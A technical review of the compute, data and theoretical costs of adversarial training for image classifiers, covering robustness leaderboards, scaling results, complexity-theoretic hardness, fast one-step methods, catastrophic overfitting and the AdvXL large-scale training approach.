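Larger models tend to be trained on more data, so the effects of model size and data quantity overlap. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both together, the effect of data quantity shrank to 0.46 points, while the effect of size was 12.5. The choice of data mattered more than the amount. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on 142 million carefully selected images, and other models needed about 155 times as many to approach its robustness.

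These results are weak evidence about the kind of robustness that adversarial training provides. The study's attacks were changes such as shifted colours, overlaid geometric patterns and artistic renderings, and none used the model's gradients. The ordinary models on RobustBench score 0% under AutoAttack. Larger language models aren't consistently more robust either.

### Where the records stand

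In April 2026, the 2024 model with 73.71% robust accuracy was still first on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranked it first in June. Mądry and colleagues' model, at 44.0%, is now 79th. Bunzel gives 75.3% for the most robust model, but that is the AutoAttack score of a modified version of the same 2024 network. A stronger attack reduced that version to 73.1%, and the leaderboard ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy found.

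A higher result exists outside the leaderboard. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), reached 74.97% under AutoAttack with 95.76% clean accuracy. They used vision transformers, which split an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to one another. They published their training speeds on a cluster of Google's TPU v4 chips, from which the length of each run follows, assuming the usual 50,000 images per epoch:

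| Network | Epochs | Approximate hours | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 2.6 | 71.3% |
| ViT-B/2 | 6,000 | 7.9 | 72.5% |
| ViT-L/2 (larger) | 2,000 | 8.5 | 72.2% |
| ViT-L/2 (larger) | 10,000 | 43 | 75.0% |

The last run took about 16 times as long as the first and gained 3.7 points. The two middle runs took similar time, but the smaller network, trained for longer, did slightly better and needs less compute to use. Wu and colleagues also found that ViT-B/2 matches or beats the earlier WideResNet-70-16 records with little more than half the compute per forward pass. A better architecture can therefore reduce the compute needed for a given level of robustness, but returns still diminish as compute grows.

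Robust accuracy records are much lower on harder datasets. The model tables in *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, listed the best CIFAR-100 model at 42.7% in May 2026, though Wu and colleagues report 44.1%. On ImageNet, the record was 59.7% at the smaller perturbation limit of 4/255, with 78.6% clean accuracy. The best entry from 2020 has 38.1%, and most of the improvement since then had come by February 2023, when another model reached 59.6%.

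Nobody has fitted a scaling law for ImageNet as detailed as the one for CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues suggest it as future work, while Debenedetti and colleagues considered such a study impractical for them. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) points out that attacking every image throughout training makes larger experiments difficult.

### Defending against several threat models

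All these costs are for a single threat model, and robustness within one doesn't guarantee robustness to other changes. In an example from Croce and colleagues, an ordinary network correctly classified 74.4% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog, while three networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks correctly classified between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of corruption, but a developer can't assume that it will help with any particular one.

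The direct solution is to attack each training image separately under each limit, for example ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1, the last of which restricts the sum of all the pixel changes. Each attack follows its own gradients, so the steps for one can't be reused for another.

In Bartoldson and colleagues' count, the ten attack steps take 20 of the 27 units in a TRADES update, each unit being one forward pass. With *M* threat models, the attacks take 20*M* units. One more unit gives the network's answers on the unaltered images, and an update on the unaltered images and all the attacked versions takes 3(*M* + 1). Dividing the total by the three units of an ordinary update gives the training overhead:

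$$\frac{20M + 1 + 3(M+1)}{3} = \frac{23M+4}{3}$$

| Threat models | Units per update | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 9 |
| 2 | 50 | 17 |
| 3 | 73 | 24 |

The run that took 2.1 × 10²⁰ FLOPs would take about 5.6 × 10²⁰ with three threat models. Training only on the attacked version with the highest loss would reduce the overhead only from 24 to about 23, because the computer still has to run every attack to find that version. Choosing one threat model at random for each batch brings the overhead back to nine, but the network then trains on each kind of attack only a third as often.

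Networks can gain some protection against other threat models without training on extra attacks. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, trained networks only against ℓ∞ attacks and tested them against ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. Using a few convolutional layers in place of the layer that cuts the image into patches made the networks more robust to both.

Testing also takes more computation. *Auto-ART* (2026) presents an automated robustness testing system that covers 14 combinations of attack type and limit, with five each for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 and four for ℓ1. Its tests on ten RobustBench models found worst-case failures that did not show up under a single threat model. A developer who wants to claim robustness to all three types has to run the extra attacks during training and again each time they test a new version.

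## Does theory say the cost is unavoidable?

Theory shows that some of the extra data, parameters and computation needed for robustness are unavoidable, but only under particular assumptions. For some kinds of data, every method of robust learning needs more examples than ordinary learning does. A model that fits noisy data smoothly needs far more parameters than one that merely fits it. In the worst case, finding robust parameters is harder than finding an attack. Researchers have observed robust training taking nine times as much computation as ordinary training with current methods, but no theorem shows that it must take that or any other fixed multiple.

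### More data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, compared ordinary and robust learning in a setting simple enough to analyse exactly. Each input is a list of *d* numbers from one of two classes. Inputs in one class are a fixed list θ plus random Gaussian noise, and inputs in the other are −θ plus noise. The numbers in θ are about 1 in size and the noise is about *d*<sup>1/4</sup>, so the class can be identified from all the numbers together but not from any single one.

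One labelled example is enough for ordinary learning here. A classifier that compares new inputs with that example will, with high probability, get at most 1% of them wrong. If an attacker can change every number by up to ε, the number of examples *n* that a learner needs satisfies

$$\frac{c\,\varepsilon^{2}\sqrt{d}}{\log d}\;\le\; n\;\le\; C\,\varepsilon^{2}\sqrt{d}$$

where *c* and *C* are constants. With fewer examples than the lower limit, the robust error is close to 50%, which a classifier could match by always giving the same answer.

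A rough calculation shows where the √*d* comes from. Averaging *n* examples leaves an error of about *d*<sup>1/4</sup>/√*n* in each of the *d* numbers the classifier has learned. In a new input, the evidence for the correct class adds up to about *d*. An attacker who shifts every number in the input by ε can exploit all these errors and remove about ε*d* × *d*<sup>1/4</sup>/√*n* of that evidence. The classifier stays correct only if this is less than *d*, so *n* must exceed about ε²√*d*. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528. At the same ε, robust learning would need about seven times as many examples for the larger images, while one example would still be enough for ordinary learning.

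The lower limit applies to every learning algorithm, even one with unlimited computing power. The attacker makes the best estimate of θ that the examples allow, then subtracts it from inputs of one class and adds it to inputs of the other. An algorithm that has seen only those examples then can't tell the two classes apart. According to *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), later work extended the result from ℓ∞ limits to other measures of the change to an input.

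But robustness needs no extra data in a second setting that Schmidt and colleagues studied, where every number in the data is either +1 or −1. A classifier can round each number to the nearer of the two, which undoes any change smaller than 1, so a single example is again enough. The handwritten digits in MNIST are nearly black and white, and adding a rounding layer to the network sharply reduced the number of images needed for robustness there. On CIFAR-10 it made no significant difference. How much extra data robustness requires therefore depends on the task and can't be predicted from the number of pixels.

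Experiments suggest that photographs are closer to the harder case. Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on increasingly large subsets of three image datasets, and reaching a given robust accuracy always took many more images than the same clean accuracy did. On SVHN, which has over 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

The extra images don't all need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the robust error into two parts: how often the classifier is wrong on unaltered inputs, and how often an attack changes its answer. Measuring the second doesn't require labels. This saves labelling work, but the developer still has to attack and train on every image. More data may not remove the loss of clean accuracy either. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data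 Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, proved that in simple settings like the two above, extra data can at first widen the gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary models.

### More parameters

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, asked how large a model must be to fit its training data smoothly. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, which is the steepest rate at which the model's output changes as its input moves. If the constant is small, a tiny change to the input can't move the output far. For *n* training examples of *d* numbers each and a model *f* with *p* parameters, they proved that, ignoring constants and logarithms,

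$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\frac{g}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

Here σ² is the amount of noise in the labels, and *g* is how far the model's average squared error on the training data falls below σ². The error can fall below σ² only if the model fits some of the noise.

Take 1,000 examples of 100 numbers each, and set *g*/σ to 1 for simplicity:

| Parameters | Lowest possible Lipschitz constant |
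|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 3.2 |
| 100,000 | 1 |

About 1,000 parameters are enough to fit 1,000 examples of 100 numbers each, but the fitted function must be steep somewhere, so moving the input by 0.1 can change the output by 1. Ensuring that the output never changes by more than the input takes 100 times as many parameters, one for every number in the training data.

The proof works by counting functions. In high dimensions, a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs, provided the data are spread out in a suitable way. The chance that a given function with Lipschitz constant *L* matches *n* random labels is therefore tiny, about *e*<sup>−*nd*/*L*²</sup>. A model with *p* parameters can represent roughly *e*<sup>*p*</sup> meaningfully different functions. For one of them to match the labels, *p* must be at least about *nd*/*L*², which rearranges to the formula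 above. The limit can't be raised much, because *n*(*d* + 1) parameters are enough to store every example and place a smooth bump on each.

Bubeck and Sellke's condition on how the data are spread is called isoperimetry. It holds for Gaussian data and for points spread evenly over a sphere, and they hope that something similar holds for real images. They also require that no parameter be astronomically large. They prove that without this limit the law can fail for networks with three layers, and *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) addresses the two-layer case. The law still applies to a small network made by training a large one and then compressing it.

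Applying it to real images requires a lot of guesswork, as Bubeck and Sellke stress. Photographs vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels, so *d* should be a smaller "effective dimension". They took this to be a couple of orders of magnitude below the pixel count and concluded that a good robust model for ImageNet might need 10<sup>10</sup> to 10<sup>11</sup> parameters, when the robust networks of the time had 10<sup>8</sup> to 10<sup>9</sup>. But they also cite an estimate that ImageNet's effective dimension is about 40. With 14 million images, that gives 5.6 × 10<sup>8</sup> parameters, a size those networks had already reached. Because the estimates differ so much, they are little help in working out how large a network a developer has to pay for.

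The law can also be avoided, because it covers only models that fit the noise in their training data. Bubeck and Sellke point out that early stopping can prevent this fitting, and cite experiments by Rice and colleagues as support. Training on a constant supply of new images, as Bartoldson and colleagues did, should have a similar effect. Their best CIFAR-10 model has only about 1.2 parameters for each different training image, far too few to fit them all smoothly.

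The original law concerns models that output a number. The Lipschitz constant can mislead for classifiers, because multiplying all of a network's scores by ten makes the constant ten times larger without changing any answer. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the average distance from an input to the nearest point where the classifier's answer changes. It finds the same pattern under isoperimetry and some technical conditions. A classifier that fits its training data with about *n* parameters must have a small average distance, and a large average distance requires about *nd* parameters.

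### Harder computation

Even with enough data and parameters, someone has to find parameter values that work. Results on this come from complexity theory, which sorts problems by how quickly solving time grows with problem size. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and nobody knows a method that quickly solves every case of even one of them.

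Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed that verifying a ReLU network exactly is NP-complete. (A ReLU is a unit that replaces negative numbers with zero, and most image classifiers contain many of them.) The question is whether any input in a given range produces an output in a given range. Their proof turns a well-known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the problem is to find true-or-false values that satisfy all of them. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can test a clause:

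$$y = 1-\max\big(0,\;1-(q_1+q_2+q_3)\big)$$

The result is 1 if at least one of the three terms is true and 0 otherwise. The results for *n* clauses add up to *n* only if the input satisfies the whole formula, so anyone who could always verify networks quickly could also solve 3-SAT quickly. The problem stays NP-hard for networks with just one layer, according to *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021). An expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), fills a gap in the original proof by proving a limit on how many digits a solution can need.

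In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) extended this to attack and defence. They proved that finding an adversarial example for a ReLU classifier is NP-complete, and that finding parameters that make the classifier robust is harder still, even for a single input.

The attacker looks for an allowed change to the input that alters the network's answer. Checking a proposed change is easy, since it only takes running the network on the changed input. The developer looks for parameters for which no allowed change alters the answer. Even checking proposed parameters is hard, because it means ruling out every possible attack.

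Complexity theorists arrange such problems in a series of levels called the polynomial hierarchy. NP is on the first level. Problems of the form "is there a choice that works against every response?" are on the second, in a class written Σ₂ᴾ, and robust training is among the hardest of these. Even a machine that solved any NP problem instantly couldn't solve all Σ₂ᴾ problems quickly, unless the two levels turn out to be the same. Nobody has proved that they differ, but *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming* (2024) describes this as a common assumption in the field.

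If the levels do differ, then no version of adversarial training can find robust parameters for every network in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, even with a perfect attack before every update. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, makes the same argument about detecting backdoors. Wurm also studied repair, changing a few parameters of a finished network so that it meets a specification. If the new values must come from a finite list, repair is no harder than the second level. Wurm conjectures that it is as hard as any problem at that level.

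### Why worst-case results say little about the bill

Marro and Lombardi's theorem requires a rule about which parameters are acceptable. Otherwise a developer could set every weight to zero, and the network would be perfectly robust because it would give every input the same answer. The theorem allows any rule that a computer can check quickly, and its proof uses networks that encode logical formulas. The theorem shows that no efficient method can work for every network and rule, but it doesn't establish how hard it is to train an ordinary image classifier on photographs.

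Ordinary training is also hard in the worst case. Researchers proved it NP-hard in 1988, and later work placed the training of two-layer ReLU networks in a class that theorists believe goes beyond NP (reviewed in Doron-Arad, 2024, *On the Hardness of Training Deep Neural Networks Discretely*). Developers can still train networks because they need good parameters, not the best possible ones. Worst-case hardness therefore can't explain the ninefold overhead, and a better method might need fewer attack steps without contradicting any of these theorems.

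Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, tested whether adding random noise to every weight removes the contrived hard cases for exact verification. Under a standard assumption, there is still no exact method that is fast on average for every starting network. Those starting networks can be as contrived as before, so we can again conclude little about trained ones.

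Attacks, at least, are much easier in practice than the theory suggests. Marro and Lombardi measured the smallest change to an image that alters a network's classification, first with a pool of seven quick attacks and then with an exact solver. They used about 2,200 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. On average, the quick attacks overestimated the size of this change by 2.04% to 4.65%, depending on the dataset and attack settings. With the faster settings, the attacks took about eight hours on one desktop computer, while the main experiment, including the exact solver, took 45,000 core-hours on a cluster.

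The networks had only 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, and the best CIFAR-10 model is more than 4,000 times larger than the largest of them. Marro and Lombardi also left out the 12% of MNIST cases and 16% of CIFAR-10 cases in which the solver couldn't confirm the exact distance, and the quick attacks may do worse on those. Still, the results suggest that an attacker rarely needs to solve the NP-complete problem exactly. That also helps the developer, who uses the same quick attacks in training.

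Marro and Lombardi suggest that the gap between the levels helps explain why researchers keep breaking new defences. Many of those failures have simpler explanations, such as the obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues found.

A defence that runs at query time can reverse the asymmetry. Marro and Lombardi's *Counter-Attack* attacks each input as it arrives and flags it if a small change would alter the answer. With an exact attack, running this defence is NP-hard, while fooling it is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, because the attacker has to find an altered input that the network gets wrong and whose neighbours all get the same wrong answer. The operator then pays to run an attack on every query, and someone has to deal with the flagged inputs.

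### Seconds to attack, hours or days to train

Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues (2024), in *A Training Rate and Survival Heuristic for Inference and Robustness Evaluation (TRASHFIRE)*, observe that finding an adversarial example takes seconds, while training takes hours or days. They divided the training time per image by the expected time for an average attack, and counted a model as broken if the result was above 1. They tested ResNets with 18 to 152 layers, using six attacks and four defences that need little computation, such as adding noise or rejecting answers given with low confidence. Every combination did very badly against the two simplest gradient attacks. Deeper networks took slightly longer to break, mainly because each query took more time.

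Meyers and colleagues left out adversarial training because it would have taken too long, so their results cover only defences that were already likely to fail. Their measure also works poorly for robust networks. Attacks on an undefended network usually succeed given enough time, but many attacks on a robust one never do.

Counting forward passes measures the imbalance for adversarial training better. The best CIFAR-10 model trained on 500 million images at 27 passes each, or 13.5 billion passes. Running all of AutoAttack on an image that withstands it takes about 8,800, counting each gradient iteration as two. Training therefore took as much computation as about 1.5 million complete attacks, and nearly three-quarters of the test images withstood them. An attacker who needs just one mistake still has a huge advantage, since trying a handful of images takes very little computation. But the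 attacker's computation grows with every image tried, while the developer only has to train the model once.

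## How far can adversarial training be made cheaper?

On small image datasets, the best fast methods take a third to a half as long as multi-step adversarial training and reach nearly the same robust accuracy. On ImageNet, a project called AdvXL trained a network with about a fifth of the compute that an earlier group had used for the same type of network, but its robust accuracy was at least one point lower. Most of the reduction in compute comes from using weaker attacks during training, which sometimes makes robustness collapse. The AdvXL researchers also put the compute they saved into much larger models and ended up using 12 times as much as the previous record.

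### Reusing gradients

Shafahi and colleagues saw that extending an update's backward pass to the pixels takes almost no extra work, so one pass can serve both the update and an attack step. Their "free" adversarial training works as follows:

1. The computer adds the current perturbation to a batch of images and runs one forward and one backward pass.
2. It updates the parameters, moves every pixel by the full limit in the direction that increases the loss, and brings back any pixel that has crossed the limit.
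3. It repeats this *m* times on the same batch, building on the same perturbation.
4. It moves to the next batch and starts from the perturbation left over from the last one.

The developer divides the number of epochs by *m*, so the total number of updates stays the same. With *m* = 8, training on CIFAR-10 took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for seven-step PGD training. Robust accuracy under a 20-step attack was 46.8%, slightly above the 45.8% from PGD training, and clean accuracy was 86.0%. With *m* = 2, robust accuracy was only 33.9%.

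Free training did worse on ImageNet. At a limit of 4/255, a ResNet-50 reached 31.8% robust accuracy in 3,016 minutes, while two-step PGD training reached 36.3% in 10,435. Shafahi and colleagues nearly closed the gap by free-training a ResNet-152, which reached 36.0% but took about 2.4 times as long as the free-trained ResNet-50. The longer training uses up much of the saving, and the operator has to run a network with three times as many layers on every query.

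Much of free training's advantage also depended on slow training schedules. Wong and colleagues gave three methods the same modern learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic, then measured how long each took to reach 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Epochs | Seconds per epoch | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, seven steps | 10 | 105 | 17.5 |
| Free, *m* = 8 | 80 | 13 | 17.4 |
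| One step from a random start | 15 | 25 | 6.3 |

Free training made each epoch eight times faster than PGD training but needed eight times as many epochs.

### One attack step from a random start

The fastest method in that table is nearly the same as the one Goodfellow and colleagues used in 2014, which researchers had long dismissed because networks trained with it failed against multi-step attacks. Wong and colleagues added PGD's random start and took a single attack step of 10/255, with the usual projection back to the 8/255 limit. An epoch takes about twice as long as in ordinary training.

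After 12 minutes of training on one consumer GPU, this method gave 83.8% clean accuracy and 46.1% accuracy under a 50-step attack with ten restarts. Without the random start, clean accuracy was 85.2% and robust accuracy was 0.0%. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 2/255, the method matched free training's 43% robust accuracy in 12 hours instead of 52, partly because it began with smaller images and used lower-precision arithmetic. Its clean accuracy was 3.5 points lower.

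On CIFAR-10, training with a one-step attack still left the network almost five points less robust than Wong and colleagues' 69-minute PGD run did. A developer who wants those points needs either more attack steps or a better one-step method.

### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training can also fail completely. Wong and colleagues found that using a step size of 16/255 instead of 10/255 reduced robust accuracy to zero, even with the random start. In this failure, which they called catastrophic overfitting, a network that was becoming robust suddenly loses its resistance to multi-step attacks but still resists the one-step attack used in training.

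In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) recorded the collapse in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with plain one-step attacks. The network's accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. Between two consecutive copies of the network, saved 100 batches apart, robust accuracy fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. A developer watching only clean accuracy would have thought training was going well.

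A one-step attack measures the gradient at its starting point and takes one full-length step in that direction. This works while the loss rises fairly steadily along the step. During the collapse, the loss surface becomes so curved that the full step ends at an image the network classifies correctly, although shorter steps still cause errors. In an example from *SORA*, a collapsed network did badly against single steps of 2/255 but well against steps of 6/255. Once the training attack no longer causes errors, the network is in effect training on ordinary images, which explains the rise in clean accuracy.

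Further training doesn't repair the damage, because the damage barely changes the training loss. Pan moved gradually from a robust set of parameters to a collapsed one, measuring training loss and robust accuracy along the way. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, while robust accuracy fell by about three-quarters.

Researchers have proposed other explanations. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) treats the collapse as overfitting to a trigger, as in a backdoored model. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that a collapsed network had lost almost all the features that different classes share. These accounts describe different aspects of the collapse, and more than one could be right.

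### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Wong and colleagues ran a five-step attack on one batch after each epoch and stopped when accuracy under that attack dropped. Runs that had ended with zero robust accuracy then reached 39% to 40%, but their clean accuracy was only 71%. The attack used for this check must also be strong enough to detect the failure. In Pan's experiment, accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86% while the ten-step attack was defeating the network.

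The random start is a partial remedy, but it works less well at larger limits. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that at 16/255, training with a random start gave 22.2% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 30.7% for ten-step PGD training. The paper also introduced GradAlign, which penalises differences between gradients at neighbouring points. Later methods include N-FGSM, which starts from stronger noise; LIET, which removes information about the label; and NuAT, which penalises differences between the network's outputs on ordinary and attacked images.

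Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared over twenty methods using the same network, schedule and data. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18 trained for 100 epochs, averaged over three runs:

| Method | Minutes | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with parameter averaging | 117 | 82.4% | 50.5% |
| GradAlign | 94 | 79.4% | 48.0% |
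| NuAT | 49 | 81.0% | 50.1% |
| LIET | 43 | 80.7% | 50.0% |
| Free | 33 | 75.2% | 44.3% |
| N-FGSM | 32 | 78.6% | 47.8% |
| One step from a random start | 32 | 77.7% | 43.1% |

GradAlign prevents the collapse but needs so much extra computation that it saves only a fifth of the training time. LIET saves almost two-thirds and loses half a point. Results from the plain random start vary more between runs than those of any other method in the table, with a standard deviation of more than five points.

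Pan and Yao conclude that good one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training, but on CIFAR-10 this holds only against PGD training without parameter averaging, which scored 44.3%. Parameter averaging means using a running average of the parameters from training as the final model. The fast methods all used averaging, and PGD training with averaging narrowly beat every one of them.

Pan's newer method comes even closer. It penalises differences between the network's outputs on ordinary and attacked images in two ways, which takes three forward passes per update, and it measures robust accuracy on 1,000 held-out images after each epoch. If that accuracy falls more than eight points below its best value, the method resets the parameters to their running average, which changes much more slowly. Four CIFAR-10 runs averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack and took 1.05 hours each, compared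 with about two hours for PGD training. Without the resets, two of the four runs collapsed.

Four runs without a collapse are weak evidence, and Pan calculates that they are consistent with a true failure rate as high as 53%. The reset also has to come quickly. When Pan raised the threshold from eight points to ten in one run, the reset came an epoch later. By then the average had deteriorated too, and the network ended at 7.9%. Resets don't work for plain one-step training, because there the average drifts along with the parameters.

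Tuning can also use up the training time that faster methods save. NuAT scored 50.1% on CIFAR-10 but 14.4% on CIFAR-100, where PGD training with averaging scored 26.9%. Pan's method fell to 11.2% on CIFAR-100 with its CIFAR-10 settings but reached 27.2% after tuning. If each run takes half as long as PGD training, a developer who needs a second run to find working settings saves no time.

*SORA* avoids much of this tuning by adjusting the attack step during training. It compares the gradient used for the attack with the gradient at the attacked image, which the update's backward pass can provide with almost no extra computation. When the two diverge, the loss surface has become curved, and the method shortens the steps. It also varies their length at random so that the network can't adapt to one fixed distance. In one run of plain one-step training, a similar comparison gave warning of the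 collapse about 50 batches before it became visible. The paper reports that one fixed group of settings prevented the collapse on all the datasets and network types it tested.

### Hardening a finished model

Another way to reduce computation is to use adversarial training only at the end. In *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need*, Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong (2020) gave a normally trained network ten epochs of PGD training. The learning rate started low to preserve what the network had learned, then rose and quickly fell to limit robust overfitting.

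On CIFAR-100, this final phase took 486 minutes and gave 68.2% accuracy on clean images and 23.3% under a 20-step attack. Full PGD training of the same network took about 5,000 minutes and gave 62% on clean images and 20.5% under attack. Jeddi and colleagues describe this as a tenfold reduction in training time, but the 486 minutes can't include the ordinary training that comes first, which took about 750 minutes. Starting from scratch would take roughly 1,240 minutes, a quarter of the time for PGD training. Free training of a similar network took 780 minutes and reached 25.9% under attack.

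The gain in robustness over PGD training is also less impressive than it looks. On CIFAR-10, the short final phase reached 51.7% robust accuracy against a 20-step attack, compared with 45.8% for a PGD baseline trained to the end. Rice and colleagues reached 57.7% by stopping PGD training early, also against a 20-step attack but on a different network. Jeddi and colleagues didn't run AutoAttack, which might have given lower figures.

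The method makes most sense when somebody else has already done the ordinary training. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 2/255, hardening a standard ResNet-50 took 32 hours and gave 43.0% robust accuracy. Starting from a network pretrained on about a billion images raised robust accuracy to 50.5% in the same 32 hours, and clean accuracy from 69.5% to 74.5%. Full PGD training took about 280 hours and reached 45.0% robust accuracy.

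The comparison by Jeddi and colleagues also includes ATTA, from *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019). ATTA keeps each image's perturbation and continues the attack from it in the next epoch, so a few steps per epoch add up to a long attack. Jeddi and colleagues list ATTA at 51.0% on CIFAR-10 after 134 minutes, although the times in their table come from different studies and probably different hardware.

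### Filling idle GPU capacity

A powerful GPU working on a small network spends much of its time on fixed tasks such as launching operations and allocating memory. Zhan, Wang and Xiong (2025), in *Accelerating Adversarial Training on Under-Utilized GPU*, found that on four high-end GPUs, attacking six batches of CIFAR-10 images took about as long as attacking one. Their method, Attack Rider, attacks six batches together, shuffles the results, splits them back into six batches, and updates the network once for each batch.

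By the sixth update, the adversarial examples are five updates out of date, but a lag this short did almost no harm on CIFAR-10:

| Base method | Minutes before | Minutes with Attack Rider | AutoAttack before | AutoAttack with Attack Rider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ten steps | 162 | 47 | 46.7% | 46.8% |
| TRADES, ten steps | 185 | 65 | 48.7% | 48.8% |
| N-FGSM, one step | 36 | 24 | 43.6% | 43.3% |

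On this hardware, ten-step training with Attack Rider took only 11 minutes longer than ordinary N-FGSM, and robust accuracy was three points higher. This leaves little reason to accept the risks of one-step training. On CIFAR-100, however, robust accuracy fell by 0.7 points, so the lag can reduce robustness.

Attack Rider saves time, but the computer still carries out every attack step on every image. Other methods reduce the arithmetic without saving time. Bullet Train, for example, fully attacks only the images near a boundary between classes, typically 20% to 40% of them. Used alone on these GPUs, it took 173 minutes, longer than attacking every image, because a smaller batch took just as long to process.

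The time saving disappears once the network is large enough to keep the GPUs busy. Even with a ResNet-18, a single RTX 4090 has no room for a second batch. On Tiny ImageNet, whose images have four times as many pixels, the four GPUs could process only two batches at once, and PGD training time fell from 340 minutes to 228. Zhan and colleagues say they didn't design the method for large vision or language models that a developer pretrains once.

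### AdvXL: small images first

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* describes AdvXL, a method designed for those large models. Training begins with a long stage that uses small images and weak attacks, followed by a short stage that uses full-size images and stronger attacks. The models are vision transformers, so halving an image's width and height from 224 to 112 pixels leaves a quarter as many patches and takes about a quarter of the compute.

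The researchers tested each choice on ImageNet with a mid-sized network, ViT-B/16. All the networks in this comparison also went through the second stage at full size:

| Image width in the first stage | First-stage compute | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (20-step attack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 pixels | 1 | 75.5% | 54.5% |
| 160 pixels | 0.5 | 74.7% | 53.9% |
| 112 pixels | 0.25 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
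| 96 pixels | 0.18 | 70.0% | 49.9% |

Shrinking the images cut compute to a quarter and lowered robust accuracy by 2.0 points. Removing three-quarters of the patches at random saved as much compute but lowered robust accuracy by 8.0 points. Shrinking probably did less harm because a shrunken image still shows the whole object.

In the first stage, training with one attack step led to the same final robust accuracy as training with three, 52.5%, and took half the compute. In the second stage, using one step instead of three reduced robust accuracy to 50.6%. The network had 39.3% robust accuracy after the first stage, so one-step training hadn't made it collapse, but it needed the stronger attacks to become properly robust. For this network, the second stage took about 60% as much compute as the first.

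The researchers then increased the size of the network, the number of different images and the length of training. This table gives compute relative to the previous record holder, a 2023 model with 59.6% under AutoAttack:

| Network | Largest image collection | Images seen in the first stage | Relative compute | Robust accuracy (20-step attack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet, 1.3 million | 256 million | 0.1 | 52.5% |
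| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet, 1.3 million | 256 million | 0.3 | 54.7% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K, 13 million | 256 million | 0.3 | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K, 13 million | 789 million | 0.6 | 58.3% |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M, 400 million | 2.56 billion | 1.7 | 62.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B, 1.3 billion | 5.12 billion | 7.3 | 68.2% |

The second and third rows differ only in the variety of images, and greater variety added 1.4 points without extra training compute. The two largest collections come from the web and have captions instead of class labels, so the network learned to match attacked images to their captions.

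The largest model, ViT-g/14, has about a billion parameters. In the first stage, it was trained on 5.12 billion images, or about four passes through DataComp-1B. Each image was only 84 pixels wide and was attacked in two steps. The later stages used three attack steps on full-size and then slightly larger images, and accounted for less than 1% of all the training images. The model reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% under AutoAttack with perturbations limited to 4/255. It isn't in the RobustBench tables, where the record for robust accuracy on ImageNet was 59.7% in May 2026.

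Although the model was trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, it also reached 70.4% under ℓ2 attacks and 46.7% under ℓ1 attacks, around 13 points better than earlier models. Scale may therefore provide some of the protection that would otherwise require training against each threat model separately.

### Lower spending or larger models?

AdvXL's largest run used about 12 times as much compute as the previous record. According to the paper, the same run with full-size images and strong attacks throughout would have used about 250 times as much as the previous record, or about 20 times what AdvXL actually used.

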